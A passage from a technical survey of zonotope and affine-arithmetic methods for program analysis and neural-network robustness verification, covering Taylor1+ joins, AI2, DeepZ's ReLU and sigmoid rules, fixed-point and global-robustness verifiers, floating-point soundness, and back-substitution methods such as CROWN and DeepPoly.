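Averaging the coefficients and covering the differences with shared η symbols gives one minimal join. Another minimal join has smaller ε coefficients and tighter ranges for the individual variables. A third method joins each variable separately, which takes less computation but does not give a minimal join.

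| | x | y | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over both branches | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−5, 1] |
| Averaged coefficients | [−1, 5] | [−5, 5] | [−5, 1] |
| Second minimal join | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−5, 2] |
| Each variable separately | [−1, 4] | [−4, 4] | [−6, 3] |

The better join depends on what the program does next. The first is exact if the program compares x with y, and the second is exact if the program uses x or y alone.

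In 2009, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, presented an implementation that joins each variable separately. The central value of the result is the midpoint of the combined range. Each noise symbol receives the coefficient closest to zero between its two old coefficients, so it disappears if these have opposite signs. A join symbol covers the rest. Joining 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂ with 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ gives

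2 + ε₂ + 3η,

whose range, [−2, 6], is exactly the combined range of the two forms. If another variable is u = ε₁ + ε₂, subtracting it from the joined form gives 2 − ε₁ + 3η, again in [−2, 6]. The exact range over the two branches is [−2, 4], and plain intervals would give [−4, 8]. The join thus keeps only part of the relation with u.

Goubault, Le Gall and Putot (2012) returned to the problem in *An Accurate Join for Zonotopes, Preserving Affine Input/Output Relations*. The problem also arises for neural networks, because ReLU branches on the sign of its input. AI2 and DeepZ later applied zonotopes to these networks.

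### Tests and constraints on noise symbols

A test removes part of a zonotope, and the remainder is usually not a zonotope. For instance, the condition x + y ≤ 1 cuts one corner off the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The resulting pentagon lacks the centre of symmetry that every zonotope has. An analysis can stay sound by ignoring the test, and Goubault and Putot listed this as a drawback of their 2009 method.

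On the branch x ≥ 0 of the function f, y = x + 1 lies in [1, 2]. If the analysis ignores the test, it evaluates the branch for all x in [−1, 1] and gets the wider interval [0, 2] for y.

*A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) combines zonotopes with other domains so that the analysis can use tests. One way to use a test is to restrict the noise symbols. If x = ε₁, the test x ≥ 0 restricts ε₁ to [0, 1], which narrows every other form that contains ε₁. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) reports that a version of Taylor1+ with linear relations between noise symbols usually gave better bounds on programs with several tests. Quadratic zonotopes, which also keep products of noise symbols, were more effective on programs with many multiplications, but their implementation lacked these linear relations.

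### Taylor1+ in practice

Ghorbal and colleagues added Taylor1+ to APRON, a library with a common interface for different kinds of enclosure. They compared Taylor1+ with intervals, octagons (which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables), and general polyhedra (which allow any linear inequality).

The first test program is a digital filter that computes each output as 1.4 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a combination of inputs in [0, 1]. As in Revol's filter, the true output stays bounded while interval widths grow without limit. The second program is an industrial filter with eight stored outputs. The third approximates √A for A in [16, 20] with five iterations of a nonlinear formula.

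| | Small filter | Seconds | Industrial filter | Seconds | √A | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1.09, 2.75] | – | [−0.20, 1.20] | – | [4, 4.47] | – |
| Intervals | unbounded | 0.006 | unbounded | 0.01 | [0.51, 8.44] | 0.0001 |
| Octagons | unbounded | 0.19 | unbounded | 21 | [0.51, 7.91] | 0.01 |
| Polyhedra | [−1.30, 2.82] | 0.49 | stopped after 24 hours | – | [2.22, 6.56] | 310 |
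| Taylor1+ | [−5.40, 7.07] | 0.2 | [−3.81, 4.81] | 0.5 | [3.97, 4.51] | 0.001 |

Polyhedra give the tightest result for the small filter but are too slow for the industrial one. Taylor1+ bounds both within half a second, though its ranges are several times too wide. Most of this excess comes from analysing the filter as an endless loop. When Ghorbal and colleagues unrolled the small filter, which removes the joins, Taylor1+ followed the exact range closely. Analysing the square-root program as a loop instead of five separate steps likewise widens its range from [3.97, 4.51] to [0.62, 5.01].

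The comparison is small, and the octagon implementation lacked improvements that Ghorbal and colleagues knew would make it more accurate. The comparison still shows that arithmetic on affine forms was already precise on these programs and that the join was the weaker part.

The join also limits the number of symbols by merging many terms into one. Ghorbal and colleagues found that the number rarely became large in practice. They were also working on the reduction techniques of Kühn and Girard, which brought the control and program-analysis lines of research together.

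### Which earlier work these papers cite

The reference lists show that program analysis took its noise symbols from affine arithmetic, while the control papers reached zonotopes by another route.

| Paper | Comba and Stolfi | Hansen | Berz or Makino | Kühn | Girard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühn, 1998 | no | no | no | – | – |
| Girard, 2005 | no | no | no | yes | – |
| Goubault and Putot, 2009 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
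| Ghorbal and colleagues, 2009 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Kühn builds on earlier studies of the wrapping effect by Moore, Lohner, Neumaier and others. He believed zonotopes were new to numerical analysis and did not cite Comba and Stolfi's paper from five years earlier, which suggests, but does not prove, that he did not know of their work. Girard cites a different 1998 paper by Kühn, on zonotopes in numerical quality control, as do Ghorbal and colleagues.

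Goubault and Putot credit Comba and Stolfi with introducing affine arithmetic. Neither of the two 2009 papers mentions Hansen's earlier linear forms. Taylor1+ uses first-order Taylor forms with rigorous error bounds for functions such as the square root and the reciprocal, but the paper does not cite Berz or Makino.

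## Zonotope verifiers for neural networks

Affine layers do most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and affine forms pass through them without loss. A zonotope verifier therefore loses precision only at the activation functions and through rounding. The first such verifier, AI2, handled ReLU with general tools from program analysis. Its successor, DeepZ, used a simpler rule, which is the same as the Chebyshev approximation introduced for affine arithmetic in 1993.

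### Splitting and joining in AI2

Timon Gehr and colleagues presented AI2 in 2018. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) calls it the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. AI2 encloses all permitted versions of an image, passes the enclosure through the network layer by layer, and checks whether every point of the final enclosure gives the right label the highest score. It can use intervals, zonotopes or general polyhedra.

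AI2 treats ReLU as a program that branches on the sign of its input. For each unstable ReLU, it splits the zonotope by the test z ≥ 0, sets z to 0 in the negative part, and joins the two parts into one zonotope.

The join can discard the dependence on noise symbols that zonotopes are meant to keep. Let z = ε₁ + ε₂, which lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU output is ε₁ + ε₂ on the positive branch and 0 on the negative branch. The join of Taylor1+ gives each noise symbol whichever of its two coefficients is closer to zero, here 0 for both. If the analysis uses the test to restrict the positive branch to [0, 2], the joined form is 1 + η, where η is a new noise symbol. This form has the exact range but no longer depends on ε₁ or ε₂, so later layers cannot cancel it against other terms, and the result is no better than an interval.

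The method is also slow, because it splits and joins the whole zonotope for every unstable ReLU, although each ReLU changes only one coordinate. AI2 can delay some joins by keeping several zonotopes, up to a fixed number. Without such a limit, k unstable ReLUs could produce 2ᵏ pieces.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on perturbations that brighten the pixels of an image. Zonotopes offered a good compromise between precision and speed. With them, AI2 needed less than ten seconds on average for fully connected digit classifiers with up to 1,800 hidden units (Urban and Miné give 18,000). On the largest convolutional networks for colour images, zonotopes were only slightly more precise than intervals.

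### The DeepZ rule for ReLU

Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, which replaces the split and join with a single formula. If the input ẑ of a ReLU has the range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the output is

ŷ = λẑ + μ + με,

where ε is a new noise symbol and

λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

A stable ReLU either passes its input's affine form through unchanged or outputs 0, and needs no new noise symbol. The rule changes only the output's form and takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols.

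For z in [−2, 2], the formulas give λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, so

ŷ = 0.5ẑ + 0.5 + 0.5ε.

This form bounds the output between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, and ReLU(z) stays within those bounds everywhere on [−2, 2]. The form keeps half of the input's dependence on earlier noise symbols, whereas the join above kept none.

Singh and colleagues derived the rule by minimising an area. Any rule of the form ŷ = λẑ + β + δε restricts the pairs (z, y) to a parallelogram with two vertical sides. They considered the narrowest sound parallelogram for each slope λ from 0 to 1. For slopes up to u/(u − l), its area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ grows. For larger slopes, its area is λ(−l)(u − l), which rises with λ, so the minimum is at λ = u/(u − l).

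### Why this is the Chebyshev approximation

The parallelogram has horizontal width u − l and vertical sides of length 2δ, so its area is 2δ(u − l). Because [l, u] is already fixed when the rule applies, minimising the area is the same as minimising δ, the largest error of the line αz + β. The line that minimises this error is by definition the Chebyshev approximation.

The 1993 construction gives the same formulas. The chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) is y = λ(z − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l). The parallel line that touches the graph from below passes through the kink at (0, 0), so its equation is y = λz. The line midway between them is y = λz − λl/2, at a vertical distance of −λl/2 from each. Since −λl/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)) = μ, both the offset and the error agree with DeepZ.

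We can prove directly that no other line has a smaller maximum error by comparing values at l, 0 and u. At these points, ReLU(z) − (λz + μ) equals μ, −μ and μ, respectively. A line with absolute error below μ everywhere would have to lie above the line λz + μ at l, below it at 0 and above it again at u. This is impossible because the difference of two lines is linear and cannot change sign twice.

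Singh and colleagues say their zonotopes build on affine arithmetic. They cite Taylor1+ for the zonotopes but do not cite Comba and Stolfi. The area argument Singh and colleagues give rederives the older rule and applies it to a function that Comba and Stolfi had not considered.

The min-range approximation would have been a poor choice for ReLU. It uses the slope at the flatter end of the range, which is 0, and returns u/2 + (u/2)ε. This is just the interval [0, u], with no dependence on the input's noise symbols. The Chebyshev approximation keeps that dependence, but its range is [ul/(u − l), u], which includes negative values that a ReLU never outputs.

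### Sigmoid and tanh

DeepZ also covers two smooth activation functions, the sigmoid eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) and the hyperbolic tangent. Both are S-shaped, meaning that they increase throughout and become first steeper and then flatter. For these functions Singh and colleagues hold the output range fixed at [f(l), f(u)], the true range, and minimise the area under that condition. The result is

ŷ = λẑ + μ₁ + μ₂ε, with λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

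μ₁ = (f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))/2,

μ₂ = (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))/2.

The printed theorem omits the brackets in the formula for μ₂.

This is the min-range rule. The slope of an S-shaped function rises and then falls, so on any interval it is smallest at an endpoint, and f′(z) is at least λ throughout [l, u]. Therefore f(z) − λz never decreases and stays between f(l) − λl and f(u) − λu. The midpoint of these bounds is μ₁ and half the distance between them is μ₂, so the enclosure is sound. Adding λz back gives the range [f(l), f(u)], the narrowest any sound enclosure can have.

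A steeper line could not keep the range at [f(l), f(u)] and still enclose the curve. To keep that range, the lower edge of the parallelogram must pass through (l, f(l)) and the upper edge through (u, f(u)). If the slope exceeds f′(l), the lower edge rises above the curve just to the right of l. If it exceeds f′(u), the upper edge falls below the curve just to the left of u. Since μ₂ shrinks as the slope grows, the steepest permitted slope is the best one. This argument extends the earlier min-range rule from functions that bend only one way to functions that bend both ways.

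A comparison for the sigmoid shows what the fixed range costs.

| Range of z | Rule | Slope | Error | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | DeepZ (min-range) | 0.105 | 0.171 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| [−2, 2] | Chebyshev | 0.204 | 0.027 | [0.065, 0.935] |
| [−5, 5] | DeepZ (min-range) | 0.007 | 0.460 | [0.007, 0.993] |
| [−5, 5] | Chebyshev | 0.125 | 0.133 | [−0.26, 1.26] |

On [−2, 2] the Chebyshev error is about a sixth of DeepZ's. On [−5, 5] DeepZ's slope is close to zero, so its form is nearly a plain interval, but the Chebyshev form allows values outside [0, 1], which the sigmoid never takes. Singh and colleagues did not test the Chebyshev rule for these functions, so their experiments do not show which choice verifies more images.

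### A network with two ReLUs

The network from the discussion of interval bound propagation has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its true range is [0, 2], and intervals give [0, 4]. In affine arithmetic, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the two ReLU inputs are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. Both lie in [−2, 2], and the DeepZ rule gives

ReLU(x₁ + x₂): 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃

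ReLU(x₁ − x₂): 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄

ŷ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The range of ŷ is [−1, 3], which is as wide as the interval result, but neither range contains the other. The upper bound is tighter because the two ε₂ terms cancel, reflecting that x₂ cannot make both ReLU inputs large at once. The lower bound is looser because each ReLU form can go down to −1, while interval arithmetic keeps each ReLU output at or above 0.

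The next table shows the exchange as the slope varies. Both ReLUs use the same slope, with the smallest error term that is sound for that slope.

| Slope | Error term | Range of one ReLU | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | [−0.5, 2] | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| 0.5 (DeepZ) | 0.5 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | [−1.5, 3] | [−1.5, 4.5] |
| 1 | 1 | [−2, 4] | [−2, 6] |

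A slope of 0 gives the same result as interval arithmetic. As the slope grows from 0 to 0.5, the enclosure of y shifts down but its width stays at 4. DeepZ's choice halves the error of each ReLU but does not narrow the final range in this network. The rule is optimal for a single ReLU, but not necessarily for the network's output. A robustness proof needs only an upper bound on a difference of scores, so the downward shift helps prove a property such as y < 3.5, although it makes y > −0.5 harder to prove.

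Running both methods and intersecting the results gives [0, 3]. INTLAB does this after every operation of affine arithmetic. RefineZono, a 2019 verifier based on DeepZ, likewise stores lower and upper bounds for each neuron alongside its affine form.

The zonotope gives much tighter bounds when the ReLUs are stable. If x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], neither ReLU input can be negative, so y = 2x₁ and the affine forms give the true range, [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic still gives [0, 3] because it bounds the two sums independently.

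*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network with both inputs in [0, 1], so only the second ReLU, whose input range is [−1, 1], is unstable. The paper takes 0.5 for this ReLU's offset and error term and obtains [0, 3] for y. The correct value under the DeepZ formula is 0.25 for both, which gives [0, 2.5]. The paper's enclosure is sound but is the same as the interval result.

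### Why a parallelogram

Another verifier, Planet, had already enclosed ReLU more tightly, in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's area is −ul/2, half the parallelogram's area of −ul. In the NIPS reviews of the DeepZ paper, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), one referee asked why a parallelogram was necessary.

A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so no affine form can represent it. A verifier that keeps the triangle has to store inequalities and solve a linear program, or some substitute for one, to bound a neuron. With the parallelogram, the output is again an affine form, so the next affine layer can be applied by matrix multiplication and the range of any neuron can be computed from a sum of absolute values. DeepZ gains this speed by using a parallelogram with twice the triangle's area at each unstable ReLU.

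The forms still gain noise symbols, as in any computation with affine arithmetic. In a network with L layers of p neurons, each layer can add p of them, so multiplying a p × p weight matrix by all the coefficients takes more work in each successive layer. The total work is of order L²p³, compared with Lp² for intervals.

### DeepZ's experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR10. They took the first 100 test images from each, allowed every pixel to change by at most ε, and limited each run to ten minutes. Their ten network architectures had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units.

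The comparison with AI2 used the smallest of these networks, with values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. AI2 was slower than DeepZ and proved robustness for significantly fewer images. Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, was exactly as precise as DeepZ but up to 2.5 times slower. A verifier that solves a dual optimisation problem always ran out of time. The referee who asked about the triangle objected that Singh and colleagues had tested only the slow variant of this verifier, and that a variant with interval bounds would probably have been much faster.

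The results on large networks came from a parallel version of DeepZ.

| Images | Network | Hidden units | ε | Verified | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
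| CIFAR10 | convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

Unstable ReLUs slow the analysis at the two largest MNIST budgets. A larger ε widens the input range of every neuron, so more ReLUs become unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. With sigmoid and tanh, every neuron adds a symbol whatever the value of ε, so the time hardly changes.

Singh and colleagues had trained all the networks in the table with DiffAI, a method that uses enclosures during training to make a network easier to verify. A fully connected network of 3,010 units, trained only on attacked images, reached 95 per cent at the much smaller perturbation of ε = 0.04. The 97 per cent figure therefore shows what DeepZ can do with a network of that size trained with DiffAI, and does not carry over to an arbitrary network.

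DeepZ's results on smooth activation functions were uneven. At ε = 0.1, it verified 82 per cent of the images on a convolutional network with sigmoid units and 33 per cent on the corresponding tanh network. A second NIPS referee had seen a similar difficulty in the submitted version and pointed out that a low figure could mean either that the network is less robust or that its robustness is harder to prove. Attacking the same images would separate the two explanations, since no sound verifier can prove robustness for an image on which an attack succeeds. The published comparison includes no such attacks.

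RefineZono improves DeepZ's bounds with exact methods where these are computationally feasible. It uses mixed-integer programming for the first layers, linear programming for the next ones, and DeepZ's zonotopes for the rest. If the result is inconclusive, it starts an exact search from these bounds. On a digit-recognition network with 150 neurons, it completed such searches faster than MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming throughout. For one hard property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, RefineZono divided the inputs into 6,300 regions and finished more than four times as fast as Neurify, which uses symbolic intervals.

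### Networks that iterate to a fixed point

Some networks apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) verify one such type, monDEQ, in which each input x leads to exactly one fixed point s* = g(x, s*). The network computes its scores from s*.

Such a network contains a loop with no fixed number of passes. The usual treatment of loops joins the enclosures of all passes, which includes many irrelevant states, since only the fixed points affect the scores. Craft, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, avoids the join by applying an abstract transformer of g repeatedly until one enclosure Sₙ₊₁ lies inside the previous one, Sₙ. Because the transformer is sound, g maps all of Sₙ into Sₙ₊₁, so any true iteration that starts in Sₙ₊₁ stays there. The iteration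 converges to the fixed point and the enclosure is closed, so the fixed point lies in Sₙ₊₁. Further passes may tighten the enclosure without losing any fixed point.

Their illustration has two inputs near (0.2, 0.5), each uncertain by 0.05, and a state with two components:

s₁ = ReLU(0.5s₁ − 0.1s₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

s₂ = ReLU(0.1s₁ + 0.5s₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

The network returns class 1 if s₁ − s₂ is positive. At the centre the difference is about 0.038. Both ReLUs are stable near the fixed points, so solving the two linear equations gives the true range of s₁ − s₂, which is [0.015, 0.062]. Interval arithmetic converges to a radius of 0.025 for each component and a difference in [−0.012, 0.088], which contains zero and so does not prove that the network returns class 1. Zonotopes with the standard join also fail to exclude zero, even when the first two passes run without a join. Craft's enclosure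 of the difference is entirely positive, which proves the classification.

The remaining obstacle is testing whether one zonotope contains another, for which no efficient exact method is known. Craft uses a restricted kind of zonotope, which adds an axis-aligned box to as many linearly independent generators as there are dimensions. Let two such sets have the same centre and the same box, and let the columns of A and A′ be their generators. The entries of A⁻¹A′ are the coefficients that express the second set's generators in terms of the first's, and the first set contains the second if the absolute values in each row sum to at most 1. The test can miss a containment but never reports a false one. In p dimensions, it takes on the order of p³ operations if the number of generators is proportional to p, compared with about p⁶ for an earlier approximate method.

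Craft applies the DeepZ rule at each ReLU but adds the new error to the box instead of creating a new generator. The next affine layer turns the box into generators, so Craft regularly reduces their number with an order-reduction method from control theory. Müller and colleagues report that Craft ran about 100 times as fast as the previous best verifier for these networks, handled networks about ten times as large, and certified 25 per cent higher accuracies.

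Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention layers that multiply activations by each other, so a zonotope verifier also needs the product rule of affine arithmetic and loses precision at every product. Attention then divides by a sum of exponentials, and the verifier cannot continue if its enclosure of that sum contains zero. Min-range approximations of the exponentials avoid this because they keep every term of the sum positive.

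### Global robustness with differential zonotopes

The verifiers above prove robustness around one image at a time. Athavale and colleagues (June 2026) address global robustness, which concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a region. No useful classifier can give both inputs the same label in every such pair, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. The property therefore includes a confidence threshold τ. In the asymmetric version, if the network classifies x with confidence above τ, every input within ε of x must receive the same label. The symmetric version, which Athavale and colleagues introduced, requires matching labels only when the confidence is above τ for both inputs.

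The dependency problem returns when a proof has to compare two runs of the same network. Suppose two copies of the two-neuron network receive the same input in [0, 1] × [0, 1], so their outputs are equal. If a verifier analyses the copies separately, each gets its own error symbol at the unstable ReLU. With the DeepZ rule, the verifier then computes the difference of the two outputs as 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

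A differential zonotope adds a third set of affine forms for the difference between the two runs and updates it at each layer. An affine layer multiplies the difference by the weight matrix. For a ReLU, a rule bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), where Δ is the difference so far. The rule gives 0 when Δ is 0. Earlier work by Teuber and others used this method to show that two networks agree on the same input.

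For global robustness the two inputs differ, so the verifier must describe all permitted pairs at the start. For an input range with centre c and radius r, Athavale and colleagues write

x̂ = c + (r − ε/2)ε₁ + (ε/2)ε₂

ŷ = c + (r − ε/2)ε₁ + (ε/2)ε₃,

where ε without a subscript is the permitted perturbation. The shared symbol ε₁ moves both inputs together, and the other two separate them by at most ε. They proved, and checked with a proof assistant, that these forms describe exactly the pairs in which both inputs lie in the range and differ by at most ε. More obvious encodings either omit some pairs or include inputs outside the range.

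TwoSafe uses linear programs at the output to look for a pair of inputs with different labels and sufficient confidence. If the result is inconclusive, it halves the range of a noise symbol and analyses both halves. Halving the input range of both runs instead would miss pairs whose inputs lie on opposite sides of the cut.

The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours, with the time in brackets. The tested thresholds were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, but not every network was tested at all five.

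| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

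The previous tool for this property verified only the first network; on the others it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. TwoSafe's results are a large advance on a method limited to about 15 ReLUs, but the perturbations are small. All inputs are on scales of width 1 or 2, and at ε = 0.01 the activity network had a real counterexample to the symmetric property with a threshold of 0.6. That network was also trained to favour sparse weights, which are known to make verification easier. Global robustness has still been verified only for networks far smaller than the 88,500 units that DeepZ handled around single images.

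### Rounding errors in the verifier

A verifier that computes with ordinary floating-point numbers can lose soundness through rounding, and several verifiers of 2018, including Fast-Lin, ignored this. DeepZ replaces every coefficient of an affine form with a narrow interval:

x̂ = [α₀, β₀] + [α₁, β₁]ε₁ + … + [αₙ, βₙ]εₙ.

The verifier rounds the lower ends of its intervals down and the upper ends up. Because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, it also adds small error values, following a method Antoine Miné published in 2004.

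Ordinary affine arithmetic puts rounding errors into a new noise symbol. DeepZ is closer to Hansen's method, which uses interval coefficients, although DeepZ still creates new symbols for the errors of activation functions. In both methods, equal terms no longer cancel completely, but with sixteen-digit coefficients the remainder is usually negligible.

### Rounding errors in the deployed network

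Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this care guarantees bounds for the wrong function. DeepZ's bounds contain the output the network would produce in real arithmetic. Users run a floating-point approximation of that network, and its output may lie outside the bounds. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still verify a different function from the one in use.

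Rounding makes the program's result depend on precision and on the order of operations. Double precision gives 1 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, but single precision gives 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Graphics processors and numerical libraries also add the terms of long sums in different orders, and the order can change between runs.

One of their sums shows how a sound interval can miss an output. A neuron in double precision adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, and then subtracts 2⁵³. In that order, every intermediate result is exact, and interval arithmetic returns [512, 512], which contains the exact value. Another library might start with 2⁵³. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again after rounding, so adding the 512 ones one at a time changes nothing, and the final result is 0, which is outside the interval.

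Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds can fail in this way in any environment that allows additions in every order. A plain sum of constants has no dependence for affine forms to record, so they reduce to intervals. Miné's error values make DeepZ's intervals slightly wider, but the same result holds for them.

Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on digit networks with planted faults that appear only in certain computing environments. Every verifier missed the fault that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. DeepZ detected the other two order-dependent faults. The researchers attribute its detection of the harder one to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of addition in the verifier may happen to cover the faulty output.

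The weights in these networks were chosen to produce the failure, so the tests are weak evidence of how often verified bounds fail for ordinarily trained networks. The tests matter most when a network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier. Ordinary networks can also be affected, though, since Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering additions.

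The problem can be solved if the deployed program always uses the same known order, precision and rounding. Bound propagation can then follow the program step by step, giving bounds that contain both its output and the exact one. If the order can vary, the verifier must find one that gives the smallest or largest result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Sorting the numbers by size is not enough to find it. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known bound, as another way to get guarantees for the deployed network.

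## Linear relaxation and back-substitution

DeepZ carries affine forms forward from a network's inputs to its outputs. Another family of verifiers starts at an output and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier neurons until only the inputs remain. Like DeepZ, these verifiers replace each activation function with linear expressions, and the simplest verifier in the family computes the same bounds as zonotope propagation.

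### Two lines around an activation function

A linear relaxation of an activation function σ on an input range [l, u] is a pair of linear functions that enclose it there:

αz + β ≤ σ(z) ≤ γz + δ for every z in [l, u].

For an unstable ReLU, the lowest upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is λ(z − l) with λ = u/(u − l). The lower line can be az for any slope a from 0 to 1, since every such line meets the ReLU at 0 and never rises above it. On [−2, 2], the upper line is 0.5z + 1 and the lower line might be 0, 0.5z or z. For a stable ReLU, the two lines coincide.

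DeepZ's parallelogram is a linear relaxation in which both lines have slope λ. An affine form has only one coefficient for each noise symbol, so it cannot represent two lines with different slopes.

### Working back from the output

To find an upper bound on an output, back-substitution starts with the output as a linear combination of the activations in the last hidden layer. The verifier replaces each activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line. It replaces those with negative coefficients with their lower lines, because lowering these activations raises the output. The result is a linear expression in the layer's ReLU inputs, which are exact affine functions of the previous layer's activations. The verifier substitutes these functions, collects the terms, and repeats the process until it has a linear function of the network's inputs. It computes the maximum of this function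 over the input box using the same sum of absolute values that gives the range of an affine form. For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the upper and lower lines.

The verifier needs the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron to draw the lines. It computes these intermediate bounds by treating each neuron in turn as an output, starting with the first layer.

Adding a layer to the small network from earlier sections shows how the signs matter. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

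a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

v = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) − ReLU(a₁ − a₂).

The true range of v is [0, 2], and interval arithmetic gives [−2, 4]. Suppose the verifier uses the lower line 0 for every unstable ReLU. Then a₁ lies between 0 and 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and a₂ lies between 0 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Back-substitution bounds a₁ + a₂ within [0, 3], so the first ReLU in v is stable and returns a₁ + a₂. It bounds a₁ − a₂ within [−2, 2], so the second ReLU is unstable.

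For the lower bound on v, the second ReLU has the coefficient −1 and takes its upper line:

v ≥ (a₁ + a₂) − (0.5(a₁ − a₂) + 1) = 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ − 1.

Both remaining coefficients are positive, so replacing a₁ and a₂ with their lower line, 0, shows that v is at least −1. For the upper bound, replacing the second ReLU with its lower line, 0, leaves a₁ + a₂, which is at most x₁ + 2 and therefore at most 3. The resulting interval for v is [−1, 3].

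In this calculation, a₁ affects v by two routes, with coefficients 1 and −0.5. Back-substitution adds these coefficients to get 0.5 before it selects a line for a₁. If the verifier instead carried the same lines forward, it would bound the two ReLUs separately, using the lower line of a₁ in one and the upper line in the other, and the lower bound on v would be −2.

### ReluVal, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

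ReluVal propagates its bounds forward, layer by layer, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. Its symbolic intervals give each neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0. It keeps the upper function if that function is positive on the whole input box, and otherwise replaces it with the constant u. The bounds on an unstable ReLU therefore usually lose their dependence on the inputs, as in interval arithmetic.

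ReluVal makes up for this by splitting the inputs, which makes more ReLUs stable. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as the solver-based verifiers of the time.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin, which works backward and encloses an unstable ReLU between the parallel lines λz and λ(z − l). They chose these lines to make the computation efficient. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had already derived the same procedure for bounding each layer in a different way, from the dual of a linear program.

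CROWN lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), Zhang, Weng and colleagues keep Fast-Lin's upper line but set the lower slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. DeepPoly (Singh and others, 2019) also works backward and chooses between the same two lower lines.

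For the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose true range is [0, 2], the upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, so the upper bound is 3. If both lower lines have slope a, they add up to 2ax₁, so the lower bound is −2a.

| Method | Upper line | Lower line | Direction | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, without splitting | u | 0 | forward | [0, 4] |
| Fast-Lin | λ(z − l) | λz | backward | [−1, 3] |
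| CROWN or DeepPoly, lower line 0 | λ(z − l) | 0 | backward | [0, 3] |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, lower line z | λ(z − l) | z | backward | [−2, 3] |

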